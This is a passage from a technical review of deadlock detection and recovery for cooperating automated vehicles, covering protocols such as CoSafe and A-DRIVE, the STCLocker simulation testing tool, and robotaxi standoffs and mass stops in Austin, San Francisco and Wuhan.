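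Giving cars the right order in which to move doesn't help when two are already nose to nose. Wang and colleagues found that most of the deadlocks CoSafe failed to prevent arose when cars were already too close for any forward movement to separate them. CoSafe has no reverse manoeuvre, so it falls back on stopping every car involved. With the driving system VAD, it cut collisions from 133 to 6, but deadlocks rose from 1 to 5. The drop in collisions justifies the extra deadlocks on safety grounds, but the stopped cars still block the road.

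Deadlocks can also form when cars cross in a different order from the one the intersection manager set. *Graph-Based Deadlock Analysis and Prevention for Robust Intelligent Intersection Management* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyses these deadlocks, including which of them can be resolved. It also proposes a scheduler that chooses orders less likely to end in deadlock if cars deviate from them.

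### Detection through a faulty channel

The dependency graph tolerates occasional lost messages because both cars in a conflict report it. In a ring where car 1 waits for 2, 2 for 3, 3 for 4, and 4 for 1, car 1 already has the two arrows that touch it. It can get the other two either from car 3's message or from the messages of cars 2 and 4 together. Car 1 misses the ring only if it loses car 3's message and at least one of the messages from cars 2 and 4. If each message independently has a 10% chance of being lost, this happens in about 2% of rounds, and the next round comes a tenth of a second later.

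A lasting failure is more serious because the fault that caused the deadlock can also hide it. In the one-way radio failure, car A waits to receive car B's details while B waits for A to cross. B reports that it is yielding to A, but A has no information about B's path, so it reports no conflict. Even with both reports, the graph has one arrow and no cycle, although neither car will move.

A localisation error can have the same effect. Suppose car D has stopped in A's path, but its position estimate puts it behind its line. In the graph, D yields to A and A yields to nobody. A has stopped only because its sensors detect D, and the graph does not include that wait.

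CoSafe's cruder rule would probably catch the second case. It draws an arrow from any stalled car to any car with an overlapping path, so a position error of a few metres makes little difference. But it still needs the cars' reports. Wang and colleagues tested poor communication by delaying or dropping messages, again with the driving system that had 4 deadlocks without CoSafe and 1 with it. The system had 3 deadlocks when messages were delayed by half a second and 2 when 30% were lost. These faults affected only the roadside unit's instructions to the cars, and the reports it used for detection arrived intact.

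A time limit is a useful backup because a car can measure how long it has been stationary without its radio or an accurate position.

### Breaking a tie at random

After cars detect a deadlock at an empty intersection, one of them has to go. *Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection* (2019) uses chance to break the deadlock. A car detects a deadlock when every car is stationary and behaving as predicted. It then accelerates with a probability of 0.25 if it ranks itself first or had already detected the deadlock one step earlier.

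If four stuck cars all try this in the same step, exactly one starts about 42% of the time. If none starts, they lose only a step. If two or more start at once, their sensors may stop them in time, but they could then block each other inside the intersection, which is harder to resolve. In the simulations, the car accelerates at 10 metres per second squared, more than most real cars can manage.

The paper argues that deterministic choices alone cannot avoid such standoffs, which is true of identical cars in identical situations. But if cars have different identification numbers and can exchange them, they can use the numbers to choose one car, as Khayatian's do. Exchanging random numbers works equally well and spreads the delays more fairly, because the same car isn't always the one delayed.

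Making each car wait for a random time is less effective than having a roadside unit coordinate them. Wang and colleagues tested a version of CoSafe in which each conflicting car had a 50% chance of braking for 0.25 to 2 seconds. It produced 8 deadlocks and 26 collisions, compared with 1 deadlock and 2 collisions when the roadside unit coordinated the cars. Random braking was also worse than no intervention, since there were 4 deadlocks and 21 collisions without CoSafe. The coordinated version also stores which car yields to which, so that two cars do not keep swapping priority.

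### Backing up with A-DRIVE

A-DRIVE, the recovery protocol of Aoki and Rajkumar, covers deadlocks at an empty intersection as well as those in which a car has to reverse. Each car is in one of six states:

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| NOT AROUND INTERSECTION | The car is not near any shared stretch of road |
| APPROACH | It is getting close to one |
| WAIT | It has stopped at a real or virtual stop line |
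| CROSSING | It has entered the shared stretch |
| IN DEADLOCK | It has detected that it is part of a deadlock |
| YIELDING | It has determined that it should back up |

Deadlocks involve cars in the WAIT and CROSSING states, so cars in these states keep checking for them, using their sensors, their own waiting time, a map of the possible paths and any messages they receive. Aoki and Rajkumar do not give a time limit or a method for finding cycles.

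Each car also has a location flag. The flag is 1 if the car's own position estimate puts it inside the shared stretch and 0 if the estimate puts it outside. Finally, the car calculates a yielding cost, which is higher the harder it would be for the car to back up:

χ = sD + tN.

D is the distance to the nearest passing place, or to the entrance of the shared stretch if there is none. N is the number of cars behind, and s and t set how much each part counts.

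Cars broadcast their state, flag and cost ten times a second, along with a random number and a second flag that indicates whether a human-driven vehicle is involved. Three rules then decide who goes first:

1. A car with location flag 1 has priority over a car with flag 0, which has to back up.
2. If both flags are 1, the car with the higher yielding cost has priority.
3. If both flags are 0, the random numbers decide.

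### A worked example

Aoki and Rajkumar do not publish values for s and t, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Cars A and B meet on a single-track lane, and both flags are correctly set to 1. A is 30 metres from a passing place and has two cars behind it. B is 60 metres from one and has nobody behind it. With s = 1 per metre and t = 20 per car, the costs are

χ(A) = 30 + 2 × 20 = 70 and χ(B) = 60.

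B has the lower cost, so it reverses 60 metres. If t is 10 instead, A's cost falls to 50, so A and both cars behind it have to reverse. The result changes at t = 15, where each following car counts as much as 15 metres of reversing. A sensible value for t would depend on how well the cars can reverse in a line.

N is the number of following cars within radio range, which was 400 metres in the simulations. A car 300 metres back therefore adds as much to the cost as one directly behind, even though it leaves A plenty of room to reverse. Counting only the cars between A and its passing place would be more accurate.

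The distance D also depends on what counts as a passing place. *Scene Modeling of Autonomous Vehicles Avoiding Stationary and Moving Vehicles* (2024) finds gaps on narrow roads with parked cars by checking, point by point, whether the two cars' paths leave enough room to pass. Some gaps become usable only if the automated car backs up or pulls close to the edge of the road. A car that can find such gaps may need to reverse only a few metres.

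### True position and location flag

The first rule relies on each car's own estimate of its position, which may be what has failed. The table shows how the rules apply to two cars. "Over its line" means a car has stopped too far forward and is blocking the other.

| True positions | Flag of A | Flag of B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A inside, B over its line | 1 | 0 | B backs up and A drives on |
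| A inside, B over its line | 1 | 1 | The car with the lower cost backs up |
| A at its line, B over its line | 0 | 1 | B drives on, and A backs up unnecessarily |
| A at its line, B over its line | 0 | 0 | The random numbers decide |
| Both at their lines | 0 | 0 | The random numbers decide |
| Both at their lines | 1 | 0 | A drives on, and B backs up unnecessarily |
| Nose to nose on a single track | 1 | 1 | The car with the lower cost backs up |
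| Nose to nose on a single track | 0 | 1 | A backs up, whatever its cost |
| Nose to nose on a single track | 0 | 0 | The random numbers decide, whatever the costs |

In the first row, the case the rule was written for, B has overrun its line and its wrong flag makes it back up, as a human driver would after stopping too far forward. The protocol gets the right result because B's estimate is wrong. If weak brakes caused the overrun and B's localisation works, its flag is 1, and the result in the second row depends on the costs. B will normally have the shorter distance to reverse, but a queue behind it could make A back up instead.

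Most of the other combinations also end the deadlock, sometimes with an unnecessary manoeuvre. The fourth row may not, because if A draws the winning number, it still can't pass until B backs up. Aoki and Rajkumar do not specify whether the loser of a draw backs up or waits. If it waits, half of all draws will leave the two cars stuck.

The eighth row has the worst outcome. A has a position error and two cars behind it, but the rule makes A reverse before the cars compare how much reversing each side would require, so the cars behind A would have to reverse too. The cars could avoid this by checking each flag against what the other car's sensors detect. Two cars facing each other a few metres apart on a single track are clearly both inside it.

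### When messages fail

If a car in the deadlock has no radio, or its messages keep getting lost, the others treat it as a non-connected vehicle. Any car that detects such a vehicle sets the second flag to 1, its neighbours copy the flag, and they all switch to a method that uses only sensors. This works even if the radio fails in only one direction. If A receives nothing from B but B still receives A's messages, A detects the problem and its flag reaches B.

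Without messages, cars show their priority by how long they wait. Each car backs up once it has waited for

Δ = aχ + R,

where a converts the yielding cost into seconds and R is a random time that breaks ties. The car that can back up most easily therefore moves first, and the other can drive on. Human drivers often settle such meetings in a similar way, so the method may also work with them.

Sensors can't count the cars in a queue, so the queue's part of the cost now depends only on whether there is a car behind. With the same constants as before, A's cost is 30 + 20 = 50 and B's is still 60. A now backs up, whereas B would have done so if they had been using radio. If the messages fail just after B starts to reverse, A might reverse too, unless it notices in time that B is already moving.

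Two cars can also start reversing at nearly the same moment. Let a be 0.1 seconds per unit of cost and R a random time between 0 and 1 second. A then waits 5 to 6 seconds and B waits 6 to 7. If a car needs half a second to notice that the other is reversing, both will start reversing in one case out of eight. If their costs were equal, both would do so in three cases out of four. Drawing R from 0 to 5 seconds would cut the equal-cost figure to about one in five, but could add several seconds to the wait.

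The waiting time doesn't depend on the location flag. A car that has stopped correctly at its line has no distance to reverse, so its cost is low and it is likely to back up first. Backing up frees no road, but it signals to a car over its line that it can go.

### Repeated retreats

If both cars back out of a single-track lane, they may both enter it again. Repeating this cycle is called livelock. New random waiting times should eventually end it, but each attempt takes far longer than resending a message. Aoki and Rajkumar give this as a reason for not simply copying the random delays that computer networks use after messages collide.

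A car may also have to retreat repeatedly for different cars. The yielding cost always favors the side with more cars behind, and it does not include how long a car has waited or how often it has backed up. A single car facing a steady stream could therefore keep losing, a problem known as starvation. Raising a car's cost after each retreat would fix this.

### How Aoki and Rajkumar tested it

Aoki and Rajkumar simulated a single-track road between 10 and 100 metres long. Between 200 and 800 cars an hour arrived at random in each direction. Each run lasted 30 minutes, and they measured only the cars that appeared in the last 20 minutes, because the road was still filling up before then. They compared each car's trip time with that of a car crossing at constant speed, and reported the average and the worst delay.

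A-DRIVE was compared with one alternative, in which the map gives one direction priority. A car travelling the other way always has to back up, even if it has almost reached the exit. The two protocols performed similarly in light traffic. As traffic increased, the worst delays grew longer under fixed priority, because cars in the lower-priority direction kept having to yield. On longer roads, some had to back up several times. A-DRIVE had the shorter average delay at every road length.

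Fixed priority is a weak baseline because it ignores how far each car must reverse. Suppose a lower-priority car is 90 metres into a 100-metre lane when it meets a car that has driven in 10 metres from the other end. Under fixed priority, the lower-priority car must reverse 90 metres, which takes 45 seconds at 2 metres per second. Under A-DRIVE, if neither car has followers, the other car reverses 10 metres in 5 seconds. A stronger comparison would be with a rule that sends back whichever car has the shorter distance to reverse, since that would show whether counting the followers helps.

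The assumption that passing places never fill up may also fail in heavy traffic. If 800 cars an hour arrive at each end, ten more arrive at each end during a 45-second retreat.

Aoki and Rajkumar conclude that A-DRIVE also helps at intersections, merges and roadworks, but they report results only for the long shared stretch, a single-track lane. In their simulator, cars switched to the sensor-based method when messages were lost. They do not report testing a car that overran its line or had a wrong position estimate or clock, so the first rule, which is meant for those faults, remains largely untested.

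*Deadlock detection, cooperative avoidance and recovery protocol for mixed autonomous vehicles* gives some idea of how much recovery might help. In simulation, its cars cleared a deadlock in about 6 seconds by either taking another route or moving backwards and then forwards. Avoiding deadlocks raised throughput by 35.7%, and the recovery protocol raised it by another 18%.

### Should cars need to detect deadlocks at all?

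Sinhmar and colleagues argue that a controller should make deadlock unstable, so that the cars' own movements break it up before anyone has to diagnose it. This would avoid false alarms and the need to detect a deadlock through a faulty channel.

But their own method changes only the cars' speed along a fixed path. When cars meet head-on, it relies on a separate planner to find a new path, and on a single-track lane the only new path may be backwards. Controllers of this kind could replace much of the reordering at an empty intersection, but cars would still need a way to reverse when one is stopped where another has to pass.

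## What simulation tests and road incidents show

Khayatian and colleagues set up their main deadlock by hand, with four left-turning cars arriving at the same moment. Cheng and colleagues built STCLocker, a program that searches for deadlocks in existing driving software by repeatedly simulating encounters. They used it to test two systems, Roach and OpenCDA, in the CARLA simulator. Roach was trained by reinforcement learning, and its cars exchange no messages. OpenCDA follows programmed rules and supports cooperation by radio. In each test, all the automated cars ran the same system.

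### Inferring from motion who waits for whom

Driving software doesn't normally report why a car has stopped, so STCLocker infers it. It draws an arrow from car 1 to car 2 in the wait-for graph if car 1 has stayed below about 0.01 metres per second for five seconds and the path it was about to take when it stopped overlaps, in both place and time, with the path car 2 seemed about to take. STCLocker predicts both paths with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion from past positions and speeds. If the arrows form a cycle, STCLocker flags a deadlock.

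As with CoSafe, overlapping paths don't prove that one car is waiting for the other, and a car may drive off after the five seconds. Cheng and colleagues therefore reviewed a recording of each flagged case. They confirmed an average of 68% of the cases for Roach and 40% for OpenCDA across the road layouts. When they replaced the graph with a simple timer, the figures fell to 46% and 20%.

These percentages cover false alarms but not missed deadlocks. Two cars that keep creeping towards each other, or repeatedly reverse and advance, may never stand still for five seconds, and STCLocker would then draw no arrow between them.

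### Making the cars arrive together

Deadlocks are rare among all the ways of placing a few cars on a map, so STCLocker scores each simulated encounter and builds on the promising ones. Half of the score depends on how often the cars' paths cross, not counting cars that follow each other in the same lane. The other half depends on timing. For two cars that pass the same crossing point, STCLocker calculates

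|t₁ − t₂| + v₁ + v₂,

where t₁ and t₂ are their arrival times in seconds and v₁ and v₂ their speeds in metres per second. Two cars that arrive 4 seconds apart at speeds of 5 and 6 score 15. If they arrive 1 second apart and both have slowed to 1 metre per second, they score 3. The lower score is more promising, because slow cars that arrive together are probably hesitating already. Adding seconds to speeds has no physical meaning, but it is good enough for ranking encounters.

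STCLocker then changes the encounter and runs it again. It changes the timing by shifting each car's start by half the gap between their arrivals at the crossing point. If one car arrives at 12 seconds and the other at 8, the first starts 2 seconds earlier and the second 2 seconds later, so both should arrive at 10. It changes the routes by trying several random cars and adding the one whose path conflicts most with the others, up to a limit of about six cars.

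The timing changes contributed more than the route changes. Without the timing changes, the number of flagged deadlocks fell from 65.4 to 37.4 for Roach and from 122.8 to 99.4 for OpenCDA. Without the route changes, it fell to 46.4 for Roach and 114.6 for OpenCDA. This fits the idea that near-simultaneous arrival turns an ordinary crossing into a deadlock.

### Results for the two systems

Cheng and colleagues compared STCLocker with random placement and with DoppelTest, an existing tool that searches for safety problems among several automated cars. Each method had two hours on each of four road layouts. The figures are averages of five repeats, added up over the layouts:

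| System | Method | Flagged deadlocks | Confirmed by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roach | Random | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| Roach | DoppelTest | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Roach | STCLocker | 65.4 | 46.4 |
| OpenCDA | Random | 38.0 | 21.8 |
| OpenCDA | DoppelTest | 52.6 | 29.2 |
| OpenCDA | STCLocker | 122.8 | 48.2 |

Across both systems, STCLocker flagged 188.2 deadlocks and DoppelTest, the better of the two alternatives, flagged 58.8. The totals for confirmed deadlocks were 94.6 and 34.2, so STCLocker's lead falls from about 3.2 times DoppelTest's total to 2.8 times. Some of the deadlocks STCLocker found may be variations on the same encounter, because it creates new encounters by modifying old ones.

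### Did communication help?

Cheng and colleagues compare the flagged totals, 65.4 for Roach and 122.8 for OpenCDA, and conclude that Roach cooperates better even though OpenCDA's cars can communicate. They suggest that OpenCDA's fixed rules cope badly with unfamiliar situations and depend too much on which car decides first. But nearly all of the difference disappears once the false alarms are removed, leaving 46.4 against 48.2. The confirmed deadlocks also differ by layout:

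| Layout | Roach | OpenCDA |
|---|---|---|
| Crossroads | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| T-junction | 21.0 | 10.6 |
| Roundabout | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Motorway merge | 10.4 | 19.6 |

The difference is clearer with random placement, which produced 5.4 confirmed deadlocks for Roach and 21.8 for OpenCDA. Most of this difference comes from the motorway merge, where Roach had 1.2 and OpenCDA had 11.8. OpenCDA's cars can form platoons there, which led to the standoff between a platoon's leader and a joining car. Cooperation can therefore cause cars to wait for each other in situations where independent cars would not.

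This comparison does not isolate the effect of communication, because the two systems also differ in almost every other respect. A fairer test would run OpenCDA on the same encounters with its messages switched on and off.

### Why the counts are not a frequency

STCLocker took an average of 71 seconds per encounter, so a two-hour run covered about 100. Across four layouts, roughly 12% of its encounters ended in a confirmed deadlock, whether the vehicles ran Roach or OpenCDA. Random placement was faster, but only about 1% of its encounters ended that way with Roach and 4% with OpenCDA. The same software thus appears several times more likely to deadlock when a program searches for situations that cause it.

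Even the figures from the random tests are a poor guide to how often deadlocks occur in real traffic, because the tests placed several automated cars in a small area. Estimating the real frequency would require knowing how often such cars meet and how close together they arrive. Perception errors, which the tests left out, could cause more deadlocks.

### Tests with physical cars

In the hour-long mini-car trial by Farina and colleagues, two cars always went straight on, one turned right and one turned left, at up to 1 metre per second. The trial tested whether driving, radio and scheduling work together, and the researchers do not report introducing any faults deliberately.

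Several conditions made faults less likely. The cars located themselves with laser scanners and a map made on the same track, so satellite errors could not affect their positioning. Their messages used TCP, an internet protocol that resends lost data, which turns most losses into delays. Each car also had at least two seconds to finish negotiating. If negotiation failed, the cars were meant to return to ordinary right-of-way rules, but in the trial they just stopped.

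A deadlock would be more likely under the ordinary rules, since each car would have to work out the order for itself, but the trial did not test this fallback. It also did not show what happens when the negotiation queue breaks down. Only one car negotiates at a time, so if one stops replying halfway through, the cars that entered their zones after it cannot begin negotiating.

Khayatian introduced faults in tests with model cars but measured position errors, not whether the cars blocked each other. Researchers could also study deadlock cheaply on a model track. At one-tenth scale, making a car stop 20 centimetres past its line would reproduce a two-metre overrun, and researchers could observe whether the other cars detect the problem and whether any car backs up.

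### Robotaxis nose to nose

In October 2026, pedestrians in Austin, Texas, filmed a standoff between three driverless taxis, or robotaxis: a Waymo, a Zoox (Amazon's robotaxi) and a Tesla Cybercab. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, calls it the first three-way standoff on film, after earlier ones between two cars.

The Chinese technology outlet 快科技 reported that a Waymo and a Zoox met head-on in a narrow street with parked cars on both sides, and a Cybercab became involved (*无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁*, 2026). According to the person filming, the Waymo kept edging forward. The Cybercab tried to reverse out of the way but moved back and forth several times without resolving the standoff.

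The Waymo and the Zoox probably formed a cycle, because each needed the road the other occupied. The Cybercab's movements look more like livelock. But video doesn't show what each car was waiting for, and STCLocker's rule would miss any car that kept moving. 快科技 blames the companies' separate software and reports that cars of different brands cannot communicate. That explains why the cars could not negotiate, but not why the Waymo edged forward or why reversing failed.

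A second standoff in Austin followed in early November, when a Waymo turned right at a traffic light into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with a Tesla Cybercab while another Waymo came up behind the Cybercab. This account comes from Alvarez (2026), *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, which is based on posts and photos from Chase Dowling, who was riding in the Cybercab.

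The Cybercab and the Waymo in front each needed the other's space, which again suggests a cycle. The second Waymo need not have been part of the cycle, but it left the Cybercab no room to reverse. According to Dowling, the standoff began with the wrong turn, though the reason for the turn is unknown. Alvarez mentions no messages between the cars. If the two Waymos could have coordinated, the one behind could have backed up to let the Cybercab out, or the one in front could have reversed.

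Vehicles run by the same company can still block one another. In December 2025, three Waymos blocked a narrow street in San Francisco, trapping residents and holding up other drivers, according to Hoodline's *Robotaxi Showdown Traps Drivers on Quiet San Francisco Block* (2025). IBTimes UK's *Waymo Robotaxis Trigger Traffic Jam on San Francisco Street* reports that the front fenders of two of them appeared to touch, and that the third had stopped while coming the other way. The three may have been deadlocked, each waiting for another to move. But if the first two did touch, they may have stopped because of the contact and been waiting for staff, in which case they were blocking the third car but not waiting for it. Neither account establishes the cause or mentions messages between the cars.

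### Two Waymos at a green light

Another video, posted in May 2026, shows a driver stuck behind two stationary Waymos at a traffic light. Wilson (2026) reports in *The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move* that she sat through ten green lights before calling the emergency number. The headline gives the delay as 50 minutes.

This incident looks more like a stall than a deadlock. The traffic light had already determined who could go, and nothing in the description suggests that the two cars were blocking each other. Both cars may have failed from a shared cause, such as a lost connection to the company, or only the first may have failed and blocked the second behind it. The video is not enough to determine the cause or whether the cars exchanged any messages.

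### The San Francisco power cut

The best-documented case began on December 20, 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for an answer. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed the usual number, and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m.

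A modest excess of requests is enough to cause long waits. Suppose 50 requests arrive each minute and 20 employees can each answer two a minute, or 40 in total. The backlog grows by 10 a minute, reaching 300 after half an hour, and a new request then waits seven and a half minutes for an employee. Waymo has not published the real numbers.

At some point between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos operated in the affected area. They recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, under the commission's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. But in over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo points out that not all the stops happened at dark traffic lights, and that the total may include cars waiting in ordinary congestion.

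Most of the stops linked to unanswered requests were probably not deadlocks, because the chain of waiting led to an employee outside the group of cars, whose answer could end it. These stops show the danger of making a car wait by default when no message arrives. Intersection protocols that require a Confirm carry the same danger, but here the message had to come from a person.

Some cars may also have blocked each other. Bryant Walker Smith, a specialist in the law of automated driving, saw robotaxis obstructing other robotaxis in pictures of the event. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he argues that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the company treats each car as independent. If car A is stuck behind car B, answering A's request first does not free it. If each car blocks the other, answering either one's request may not end the deadlock.

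SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) list 42 reported incidents with automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one automated vehicle, but the records do not show which was waiting for which.

A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a public transit vehicle by 41. City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services and spent over two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Even a few stationary cars can put lives at risk, although the practitioners who ranked deadlocks below collisions had reason to do so.

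Waymo attributes the slow answers to the surge in requests. The outage also disrupted mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so some cars may have had trouble reaching an employee. Smith also raises this possibility, but as speculation. Waymo has since added alerts for a sudden rise in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send requests less often. Its filing describes messages between cars and staff, but none between cars.

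### A mass stop in Wuhan

On the night of March 31, 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reports that some passengers were stranded in fast-moving traffic.

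So many cars stopping at once suggests a shared fault, and there is no sign that they were waiting for each other. "System failure" could mean a fault in the cars, the network or Baidu's computers. Four weeks later, local authorities were still investigating and had suspended the service in Wuhan, according to a Bloomberg story relayed by Reuters in *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). None of these reports describes messages between the cars.

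### What the incidents mean for cooperating vehicles

These robotaxi standoffs show that automated cars can block each other head-on on ordinary streets, and that good sensors do not always enable them to clear the blockage. The robotaxis were not following a shared crossing protocol, so the standoffs are not evidence of whether a scheme like MP-IP or A-DRIVE would deadlock in real traffic.

Messages between the vehicles would probably have helped in Austin, but only if all three companies had used the same rule for who reverses and there had been enough room to do it. If the Cybercab had followed A-DRIVE and the other two vehicles had not, it would have had to treat them as non-connected vehicles and rely on waiting times.

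A single event such as the power cut can affect hundreds of cars at once, a weakness that tests with one faulty car can miss. Direct radio between vehicles could keep working because it does not need a mobile network. However, an intersection manager without backup power would fail along with the traffic lights, and every car that needed its permission would wait.

The rate at which robotaxis deadlock is unknown, because people film the long, strange standoffs and not those that end after ten seconds. The number of deadlocks could also rise faster than the number of cars. If every fleet doubled on the same streets, with the cars distributed much as they are now, robotaxis would meet each other about four times as often.

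Official counts do not show how many stops are deadlocks, because California counts a car waiting for an employee and a car locked in a cycle of mutual blocking as the same kind of stop. The counts also leave out stops under two minutes. Waymo adds that it is not always certain a car needed help unless an expert reviews the stop. The city cannot see the detailed times and places of the stops, which Waymo treats as confidential. STCLocker's rule needs only the cars' recorded movements, so a company or regulator with those records could use it to pick out likely deadlocks and then check them by hand.
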